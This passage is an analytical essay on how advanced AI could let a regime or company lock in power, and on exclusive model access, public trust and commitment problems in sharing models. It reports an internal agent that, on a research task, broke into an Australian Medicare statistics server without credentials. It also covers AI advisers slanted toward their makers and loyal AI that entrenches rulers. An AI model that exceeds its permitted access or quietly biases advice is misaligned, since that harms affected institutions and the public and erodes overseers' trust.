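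Foreign powers can end a regime by defeating it in war. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but adopted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

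A lead in military AI could protect a regime from invasion, but the regime could still lose support when people compare it with its neighbours. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state risks losing its future leaders' loyalty if it lets them see the outside world, and falls behind its rivals if it isolates them. AI that did the country's research might ease this dilemma by letting a closed country keep up without sending anyone abroad. Only a world government would end the dilemma completely, which is why Caplan considers movement towards one the greatest political danger.

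**Deaths of rulers.** Caplan sees succession as the main cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, and calls anything that helps to solve the problem of succession the greatest technological danger. Killing fell in the Soviet Union after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. But a ruler's death does not guarantee reform. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei recalls that Deng Xiaoping had to share authority with Chen Yun, who firmly opposed economic liberalisation and wanted to return to the totalitarianism of the 1950s. If Chen had prevailed, Mao's death would have changed much less.

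Ageing may also matter less than these famous cases suggest. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in some other way first. But succession could still be the main threat to the few regimes that survive everything else, which are the ones that matter for lock-in.

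AI could remove the threat that a ruler's death poses to a regime, because an AI doesn't age and medical advances might keep human rulers alive. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who had copied his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this might not work, because each copy would care about his own happiness and safety and could come into conflict with the others. An AI designed to care only about the regime would be a safer choice for the regime.

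New technologies can change a society's values, which could threaten a group's hold on power. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such upheavals would stop if society ever reached technological maturity, the point at which it has invented everything important. Until then, AI would probably make them more frequent by speeding up invention. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a coalition already far ahead, with as many loyal AI systems as it wants, is unlikely to lose to a weaker group because of one new technology. This again assumes dominance, but faster invention is a threat to a company or government that is only slightly ahead.

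A ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with loyal AI would no longer have to fear that they might join a revolt or stand aside during one. Rebels could still fight the regime's forces, but their chances would be poor if the regime controlled nearly all the weapons and machines. Technology can also help rebels. Ord, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, mentions the internet and encrypted messages, but he sees a credible chance that the balance will shift towards governments.

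AI would thus protect its holders most against succession problems and mutiny. It would protect them less against foreign rivals, unless one power ruled the world, and it would at first increase the disruption caused by new technology.

### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance p of falling every year, its chance of surviving n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Small differences in p have enormous effects over long periods.

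| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. A regime with a 5% risk of losing power each year would have only about a 2% chance of lasting those 78 years. That doesn't prove the Kims' risk was lower, since out of fifty such regimes one would probably last that long by luck. A regime would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

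Eliminating most of the dangers to a regime is therefore not enough to make it permanent. Suppose four independent dangers each give a regime a 1.25% chance of falling every year, or about 5% together. If it eliminates three of them, its chance of lasting a century rises from 0.6% to 28%. But its chance of lasting a thousand years is still only about 1 in 300,000, because the fourth danger remains. Lock-in requires the regime to suppress every source of instability at once, including any that nobody has thought of.

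The formula also assumes that the risk never changes. MacAskill suggests that a regime could reach "lock-in escape velocity". Its leaders might at first secure their power for only ten years, but use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. If a regime starts with a 5% yearly risk and halves it every decade, its chance of lasting a century is 36%, compared with 0.6% if the risk stays at 5%. Nearly all the risk comes early, so its chance of lasting forever is also about 36%.

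This result depends on the risk continuing to fall toward zero. If it halves every decade but never drops below 0.1% a year, the regime has only a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Escape velocity is a good reason to worry about short periods of entrenchment, since a regime can take power before it has all the technology it needs for permanence. To become permanent, it would still have to remove the last small risks eventually.

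Lock-in can also occur without a lasting regime. If one dictator overthrows another every thirty years, a country might still go without free elections for centuries. MacAskill is more concerned with values that persist than with particular rulers or governments.

### Lock-in without a dictator

*Persistent Path-Dependence*, by MacAskill, argues against the view that nothing we do now, except preventing extinction, will have lasting effects. History has been in constant flux so far, but MacAskill compares it to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot.

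Several of the mechanisms in the essay do not require anyone to seize power. Parents and AI developers may become able to choose the values of the beings they create. If scientific and moral progress depends partly on new generations thinking differently, a society that designed its successors to agree with it could accidentally stop that progress. People may also become able to make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer might choose to hold their faith with a certainty that no evidence could change, and social pressure might lead many others to do the same with their political views.

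Power could also become locked in while still divided among several groups. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, every state could keep what it had. MacAskill thinks this might happen in space, where star systems may be very hard to conquer, so the groups that were richest or strongest when settlement began could keep their shares indefinitely. Castles and trenches also gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them.

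MacAskill estimates, by judgement rather than from a model, that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-run future is, mostly through something other than extinction or an AI takeover. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of the essay, he says he is not very confident that the mechanisms will appear, but that they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

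The evidence that people would use them is better. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Rulers clearly try to fix other people's beliefs when they can. But succession undid Mary's settlement soon after her death. Pope Innocent III had more success with his crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their faith had disappeared from Europe.

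### Objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values greatly. Software can in principle last forever too, but in practice it changes and rots.

These examples show that lasting a long time is not enough to make a position permanent. They are weaker evidence against the permanence of an institution that resets its AI and compares it with the original, because firms and nations are made up of people, who can't be reset. But nobody has run such an institution for even ten years. It would have to learn enough to handle new threats without learning anything that changed its aims, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every way this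 might fail. If it did fail, people would not necessarily be free, because misaligned AI might rule instead.

Hanson can also easily imagine many immortal powers competing with one another. This fits 2026, when the leading developers were close in capability. Rivals can expose a would-be ruler, offer refuge to opponents, and give people another government to compare with their own. MacAskill replies that several powers could each lock in their own territory. They could also sign treaties and build AI to enforce them, so that no government could later back out. Rivalry is therefore a good defence against one permanent world regime, but a less reliable one against several permanent local regimes. A local regime would still face the outside pressure that Caplan thinks undermined Soviet communism.

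Holders may also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power or come to better views after long reflection. But people often improve their moral views because others challenge them, and a dictator never has to listen. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become dictators are also more likely to be narcissistic or sadistic. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they could not later change themselves. If so, a ruler would keep the power to revise the system while denying it to everyone else. Under their definition, this still counts as lock-in if the ruler is very unlikely to use that power.

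Even an extreme concentration of power may be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanence must explain why the available means of correction would fail, and a long period without recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible. Jedlička similarly criticises two accounts of people gradually losing control to AI because they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as organised resistance. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Workers with scarce skills may be better placed to organise than the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812.

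*AGI and Lock-in* explains why correction would fail, but its explanation applies only once an institution is dominant and no longer needs human workers. The objection is therefore strongest before then, while strikes, courts, elections and foreign governments still have some force. A holder would have to get through that period without provoking enough resistance to stop it.

Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) questions the historical picture behind much of this debate. MacAskill's book compares society to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. The critic calls three of the book's claims contentious: that society is now unusually easy to shape, that anyone can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to go from flexibility to rigidity. The argument that AI could enable lock-in depends less on the third claim than the book does, because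 it rests on what new technology might do rather than on a historical pattern. It does depend on the second, because AI's holders cannot lock in future values if they cannot shape them.

### How likely is permanent tyranny?

Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the chance below 1% over roughly the next century. It assumes that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to make their rule permanent would have only a 5% chance of succeeding, partly because the rest of the world would resist.

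These estimates are closer than they look. Caplan's 5% would come to about 0.5% per century if it were spread evenly over a thousand years, but the spread would be uneven if the danger depended mainly on AI that arrived this century. Caplan made the estimate long before today's models existed, and 80,000 Hours calls its own calculation highly simplified and says it is very uncertain about every number in it. Both estimates cover only totalitarian rule and leave out milder forms of lock-in, such as one country's permanent dominance.

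Finnveden and colleagues give a more general reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the probability is about 10% after a century and 63% after a thousand years. The argument applies whether the state is good or bad.

### Stability worth having

Some lasting institutions protect people from tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to secure basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in something worse. They have in mind institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. For example, a government that no rebel could overthrow might still leave office after losing an election.

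The US Constitution is a modest example of lock-in. It is hard to amend, and it has helped liberal values survive for over two centuries, in a changed but recognisable form. Formation Research suggests protecting the freedom to criticise, because people can use it to question anything else that has become too stable.

The mechanisms that protect good institutions could also protect bad ones. MacAskill's book supports limits on competition between countries so that no single set of values wins too early, but Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to impose such limits could cause lock-in. Caplan has the same worry about world bodies set up to prevent catastrophes. 80,000 Hours thinks stronger international institutions may be necessary anyway, and is unsure how to weigh the two dangers.

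An AI assigned to preserve democracy would have to decide what counts as democracy in situations its designers never foresaw. Human judges face the same problem when they interpret constitutions, but they retire, and voters can eventually elect politicians who appoint different ones. If nobody could replace or overrule the AI, its interpretation would be final, even if every voter disagreed with it.

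## How exclusive access affects trust and public oversight

Courts, voters, employees and foreign governments can keep a holder from entrenching itself, but only if they find out what it is doing and act together in time. A holder with much better AI than everyone else is hard to monitor, and it may supply the AI that other people use to understand events. Exclusive access can therefore lead people to misjudge whether a holder deserves their trust.

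### Trust and trustworthiness

People trust an institution when they rely on it without checking everything it does. The institution is trustworthy if it is honest and competent enough to justify that reliance. Distrust can harm or protect people, depending on whether the institution is trustworthy. Someone who distrusts a good public health agency may ignore a warning that would have saved their life, but people who distrust a corrupt election commission are harder to cheat.

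A fall in trust in AI companies could be good or bad, depending on whether people stop trusting dishonest companies or honest ones. To tell them apart, people need evidence that would look different if a company were lying. Exclusive access can make such evidence much weaker.

Suppose one AI company in ten is secretly training a model to manipulate politicians. Inspectors examine every company and never accuse an honest one. If the inspectors' own AI is as good as the companies', they might catch nine offenders out of ten, and a company that passes has about a 1% chance of being an offender, down from 10%. If their AI is much weaker and they catch only two out of ten, that chance is still about 8%. An honest company then gains almost nothing by passing, and the public has to either trust some dishonest companies or distrust many honest ones.

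### Epistemic interference

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes three ways AI could concentrate political power. A small group could use AI to seize institutions, it could use AI to become rich enough to bypass them, or most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. The overview describes the third, which it calls epistemic interference, as the least well studied. It probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration of power by itself, but it could make a seizure of power easier, and whoever seized an institution could then control more of what people know.

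The overview tentatively suggests four causes. First, companies and governments have reasons to hide what they are doing, and even an honest company may find it hard to describe its AI's capabilities without leaking sensitive information. Second, progress may become so fast that only people with the best AI can follow it. Third, people may come to depend on AI advisers that favour their makers. Fourth, a holder may use its AI for lobbying and persuasion, for instance by studying each legislator and making each a different offer. Some of this could be unintentional. For example, an adviser could favour its maker because nobody thought about how its training might skew its advice.

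Even modest confusion can make joint resistance much less likely. Suppose ten officials could stop a holder, but only if at least six of them act. If each independently has a 60% chance of being convinced that they should act, the chance that at least six are convinced is 63%. If confusion lowers each official's chance to 50%, the chance of a joint response falls to 38%. If each official's chance drops to 40%, the chance of a joint response is only 17%. Officials may also hold back because they doubt their colleagues will join them, which would make the effect larger.

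Secrecy can also work against the holder. If it makes the officials more suspicious, so that each has a 70% chance of becoming convinced, the chance of a joint response rises to 85% by the same calculation.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A holder with exclusive access can make claims about its AI that nobody else can test. It might deny that the AI has a certain capability, or that the AI caused harm in some incident. Opponents may then spend months arguing about whether there is a problem at all, and that delay helps the holder.

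People who can't check the holder's claims may assume the worst, which hurts the holder even if it is honest. In June 2026 Anthropic maintained that the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards exposed nothing special, but the Commerce Department restricted the model anyway.

Outsiders can check some kinds of claims more easily than others. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anyone with an ordinary computer can run that check, even though finding the proof took 10,000 agents and a model nobody else had. Few claims about a company's conduct can be checked this way.

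### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government disclosed the breach three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November after a senator asked for them.

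The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run its instructions, without an account or password, on the server of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
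|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

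For most of that time, up to 54 days, even OpenAI may not have known what its AI had done. It discovered the breach by reviewing billions of its agents' training and evaluation runs. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, and did so by writing to an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for a day and a half.

Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), but the government's own record on disclosure is no better. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator over seven years, 71% of them 50 or more days after becoming aware of them. Slow disclosure is therefore common even in institutions without advanced AI.

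Unusually, in the Medicare case OpenAI was both responsible for the intruder and the only one who knew about the intrusion. Services Australia began to investigate only after its staff read the email. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the agency might never have found out.

The public also had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of the damage. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, told reporters that the agent had obtained only aggregated statistics and that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Marles added that the system had not been compromised in any way. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in the email that the agent had read parts of the server's internal files and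 created a small test file there. Marles may have had better information, because the agency had carried out its own investigation by then, but people who read both statements have reason to wonder which is right.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed to gain power over anyone, and the delay did not benefit the company. The government set up a taskforce to examine whether the breach was illegal, and the affair has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. A holder that hides a small incident can thus provoke a larger reaction than the incident itself would have. But this happens only if someone reveals the incident, and here OpenAI did so itself.

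### Advice from the holder's own systems

People already ask AI models about politics, money and health. If they come to rely on this advice, the company that built the model can influence many of them at once. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which wants to merge with its main rival. Citizens consult their personal AI advisers, most of them built by the two companies, and get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest. The government's own AI systems also favour Apex, in ways too subtle for less advanced models to detect.

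In this scenario, the public uses only the holder's weaker AI products. Exclusive access makes a bias in those products easier to hide, just as it makes a secret loyalty easier to hide. If several companies had equally good models, each could look for bias in the others' products and would have a commercial reason to publish what it found.

When people rely on the same adviser, they are also more likely to make the same mistakes. In the example of the ten officials, each made up their own mind, but if all ten had asked the same adviser, one slanted answer could have stopped them all from acting.

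The best evidence on how far AI can change political opinions comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The experiments compared participants' opinions before and after they discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one percentage point. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

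These results only weakly support the fear that a holder could out-persuade everyone else. Extra training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a follower could catch up in persuasion without a frontier model. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones might find better arguments.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters in three countries talk to models that argued for a particular candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

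Neither team tested exclusive access, where one side has a far better model than the other, or studied advisers that people had trusted for years. Their participants had agreed to take part, whereas a political campaign must first get people's attention. A biased adviser would already have that attention, and its users might not recognise its advice as persuasion, so the experiments could understate its influence. The experiments could also overstate it, because in ordinary life people hear from the other side. 80,000 Hours accepts that people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good.

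A holder would take a considerable risk by biasing its AI advisers, because an employee or a competitor might reveal the bias, and people might then doubt everything the product had told them. A holder with no competitors would run less risk, because its customers would have no alternative.

### How suspicion spreads

If people know that somebody has a far better AI, but not how it is used, they can suspect its influence almost anywhere. A candidate who loses an election could claim that the winner's backers used a secret model to manipulate voters. Litigants could suspect a judge's clerk of relying on AI that favours the other side, and readers could dismiss a leaked document as an AI forgery. Such claims sound plausible even without evidence, and the accused can't easily disprove them.

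This could help a holder, since people who no longer trust courts, elections or newspapers have difficulty using them against anyone. A holder that had abused its power could also dismiss the evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this kind of denial in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched a report of a real political scandal, then saw the politician falsely call it misinformation. The denial won back support when the report was written but mostly failed when it was a video. It did not reduce trust in the news media in general, so the experiments give more support to the claim that denials help wrongdoers than to the claim that suspicion spreads. But the experiments took place before convincing AI video was common.

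The best real case of suspicion so far comes from science. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were the mathematicians behind the rumour that led OpenAI to work on Navier–Stokes. They had worked together privately for about a year, using models including Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They made their breakthrough on 15 August 2026, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), and OpenAI set its agents to work on 1 September.

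Buckmaster says that OpenAI started using the same method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work. The method, called forcing, gives the fluid a smooth push from outside. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* quotes a statement in which Buckmaster wrote that almost nobody else was using it. Buckmaster also asked whether the drafts the pair had put into Codex had helped to train OpenAI's model, but added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

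OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. It says the rumour was only that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It divided all the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem among different groups of agents, and later offered to show the pair every prompt it had used. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared different, which Buckmaster disputes.

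The mathematics doesn't settle the question. The European Mathematical Society (2026) describes OpenAI's solution as closely related to a strategy suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also built on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the strategy there. One would expect a similar method if they did, but also if someone had passed on a hint.

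OpenAI's statements about Codex became firmer within a day. On 8 September the company said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next evening, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*, the company told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. The two statements are compatible. The denial covers the most valuable material, because the breakthrough came on 15 August, but it doesn't cover the earlier ten months or so of the project.

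Outsiders would need OpenAI's training records and the complete logs of its agents to check the denial, and the company has not published them. They could also learn something by rerunning the model without any hint about the method, but only OpenAI has the model. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

Other people reached a verdict sooner. The head of a software company, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, said that all AI laboratories read their users' chats and copy ideas from them "every day", but the article gives no evidence. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* collects public posts about the affair. One, with 263,000 views, listed true facts in an order that suggested OpenAI had trained on the pair's drafts. The economist Kevin Bryan accepted that OpenAI had followed a rumour but called the suggestion about training unfair. The rumour was unreliable too. A prediction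 that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes drew 3.4 million views, although the real result was about another problem. When a mathematician at Epoch AI tried to trace the rumour, every version led back to an OpenAI employee.

Outsiders lack the evidence to tell whether OpenAI is telling the truth, which has left it under suspicion if it is and protects it if it isn't. Either way, mathematicians now have reason to be more secretive. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour can now set off an enormous AI effort to reach the result first. Scientists who share less with one another would find it harder to keep up with a company that has its own model and thousands of agents, so the damage to trust could increase the company's lead.

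Mathematicians were also still able to organise a quick response. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that competition between AI companies could damage their field. The day before the declaration, OpenAI had withdrawn its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after criticism from researchers. But mathematicians are a small profession whose members know each other, and they had a named company to complain about. Voters who suspect that someone is using a secret model would find it harder to agree on what to do.

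### Public distrust and backlash

Surveys suggest that many people already distrust both companies and governments on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

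These surveys were conducted before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and included no questions about models that the public can't use. They can't show whether exclusive access has reduced trust, or whether the companies and governments deserve more trust than they get.

Widespread distrust may make a backlash against a holder more likely, but it may also help the holder, because people who distrust both companies and governments may not want either to restrain the other. They might be more willing to support courts, disclosure laws or outside assessors, if they trust those. A backlash can also benefit another would-be holder. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. If public anger at a company led the government to take over its best model, the government would have exclusive access to that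 model as well as an army and a police force.

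## Why holders find it hard to give up the advantage

A holder could voluntarily give up its advantage by selling its best model, publishing the weights, or handing control to a body that others trust. Others would then not need to restrain it. But holders have several reasons not to do this. Even a holder willing to share for a fair price may refuse, because nobody can credibly promise to pay.

### Four reasons to hold on

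The simplest reason is that the holder of the best AI can make money from it, reach discoveries first and influence people who need it. A holder who wanted only these benefits would share access for a large enough payment. But the people who decide whether to share may not be the ones who get paid. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models a country in which one faction rules and must give another a minimum share of its resources. If winning a war would improve the ruling faction's chance of staying in power, it may choose to fight even though peace would leave more for the country as a whole. Similarly, a chief executive might reject a deal that would enrich shareholders but end the executive's own control over the model.

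Other holders fear a worse rival. Amodei argued in September 2026 that not building AI could put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Money doesn't address this fear, because the fear is about what somebody else would do with the technology. But the fear justifies only staying ahead of a particular rival, not keeping the technology from everybody. A developer worried about China could still share its best model with allied governments or domestic competitors.

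In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a slight advantage in models would become military domination, and why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. A holder could reply that waiting for proof is too risky if the danger might arrive within months, but the Chinese government could say the same.

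A holder may also believe in its own good intentions. This belief often accompanies fear of a rival, but on its own it would lead a holder to refuse to share even with an honest and competent public institution. It is hard for the holder to test, and several competitors can each believe they are the most responsible, though at most one of them can be right.

The last reason is fear of what happens after stepping down. A former holder may face lawsuits, prosecution or a competitor that now has the same model and more money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) explains that reformers may sincerely offer to compensate a ruling elite for giving up power, but have no reason to pay once it has done so. Elites may even block technology that would make their country richer. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James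 Robinson argue that Russia and Austria-Hungary industrialised later than Britain because their rulers feared that industry would weaken their hold on power.

A holder can have all four motives and mention only the most respectable one, so its refusals may reveal more than its stated reasons. For example, a holder that cites China as its reason but won't share access with an ally probably has another reason as well.

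### Deals that both sides want and cannot make

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why countries fight when war is so costly that some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal that benefits all sides fails because at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it.

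Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would gain from agreeing to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is betrayed first dies and can't retaliate.

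The same problem arises when one side is about to become stronger. Before the First World War, Russia might have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not use its growing army to dominate the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, largely because it expected him to use them to demand more. The Finnish case is closer to AI because the islands were themselves a source of power.

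In these examples, the distrust comes from what each side will be able to do later. It can arise even when neither is mistaken about the other's character, and Fearon assumes that they understand each other's motives perfectly.

Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of commitment problem. In one of his models, a country facing a rising rival prefers to fight now if it cares enough about the future and

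Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the coming increase in the rival's chance of winning a war, and d is the fraction of the disputed resources that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the country fights when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points, for instance from 40% to 70%. With a smaller rise, a peaceful deal is possible.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to countries racing to build superintelligence. It concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds, mainly because of commitment problems. A country close to success could promise to treat its rivals well afterwards, but they could not enforce the promise once it had the technology.

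### A worked example

Suppose exclusive access to a model produces benefits worth 100, of which the holder gets 70 and everyone else 30. If the holder shares the model, more people can use it, and the total rises to 120, with 60 for each side. The holder loses 10 by sharing and the others gain 30. The others could therefore pay the holder anything from 10 to 30 without leaving either side worse off. A payment of 20 would make each side better off by 10.

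| What happens | Holder | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder keeps exclusive access | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| The holder shares and the others pay 20 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| The holder shares and the others don't pay | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| The others pay 20 and the holder doesn't share | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the holder shares the model first, the others already have their 60 and would lose by paying. The holder foresees this and keeps the model. If the others pay first, the holder has 90 by keeping the model and 80 by sharing it, so the others expect it to keep the model and don't pay. Both sides end up in the first row, although both prefer the second.

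Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus, the amount cooperation adds to what the sides could secure alone. In this example, the surplus is 20, but sharing raises the amount the others can secure from 30 to 60, a shift of 30. The deal would need no promises if the holder kept enough control after sharing to limit the others to 45, because the holder would then have 75, more than it started with. Selling access over the internet works somewhat like this, because a developer can raise the price or cut a customer off. But the customers still depend on the holder, and they may have wanted to end that dependence.

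The example leaves out Fearon's other problem. Outsiders can't measure what a secret model is worth, so a holder who would lose 10 by sharing has reason to claim it would lose 25. The others may then refuse to pay even a holder who is telling the truth. The example also assumes that sharing does no harm. If the model could help criminals do damage worth more than 20, sharing would reduce the total below 100, and no payment could make up for the loss.

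### Making promises believable

The two sides could trade access for money in stages. In each of ten rounds, the holder would open up a tenth of the access. The holder would lose 1 and the others would gain 3, and they would then pay the holder 2. If they didn't pay, the holder would stop, having lost only 1.

The exchange can break down if the number of rounds is fixed. Nothing follows the tenth round, so the others have no reason to pay in it, and the holder has no reason to share. The ninth round is then effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. The exchange is more stable if nobody knows when it will end, which is plausible for AI because developers keep producing new models to share. Suppose a missed payment ends the exchange for good, and each round has a two-in-three chance of being followed by another. The others gain 3 once if they cheat.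 If they pay, they gain 1 per round for an average of three rounds, which is the same total. If the chance of another round is any higher, paying is better.

Staging also requires something that the holder can hand over in small pieces. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which countries bargain over land that brings military strength. They never fight as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly, but conceding a mountain pass can change it so much that the bargaining breaks down. A developer can easily divide access to a model by customer, subject or computing power, but a tenth of the model's weights wouldn't be a tenth as useful as the whole. A model that could automate AI research might be like the mountain pass, since even limited access could let a rival start speeding up its own research.

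An outside guarantor could solve the problem in one step. The others would deposit 20 with it, and it would pay the holder after checking that the holder had shared the model. A court or a bank can do this for an ordinary business deal. With a secret model, the guarantor would also have to verify that the holder wasn't keeping back a better one. It would have to be strong enough to enforce the agreement against both sides, and it must not want the model itself. A government might be strong enough but want the model. When governments make deals with each other, there is no stronger authority to act as guarantor.

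Developers could also promise to share before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose two have equal chances of becoming the holder. Without an agreement, each has an even chance of 70 or 30, an average of 50. If they agree to share, each gets 60 for certain, so both should sign without any payment. But a developer that puts its own chance of winning above 75% would refuse, because it expects more than 60 without the agreement. Developers should therefore make the promise early, while the race is open. The eventual leader would still gain 10 by breaking it, so each developer would need to put up a deposit of more than 10 that it would lose if it didn't share.

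### Why elites extended the vote

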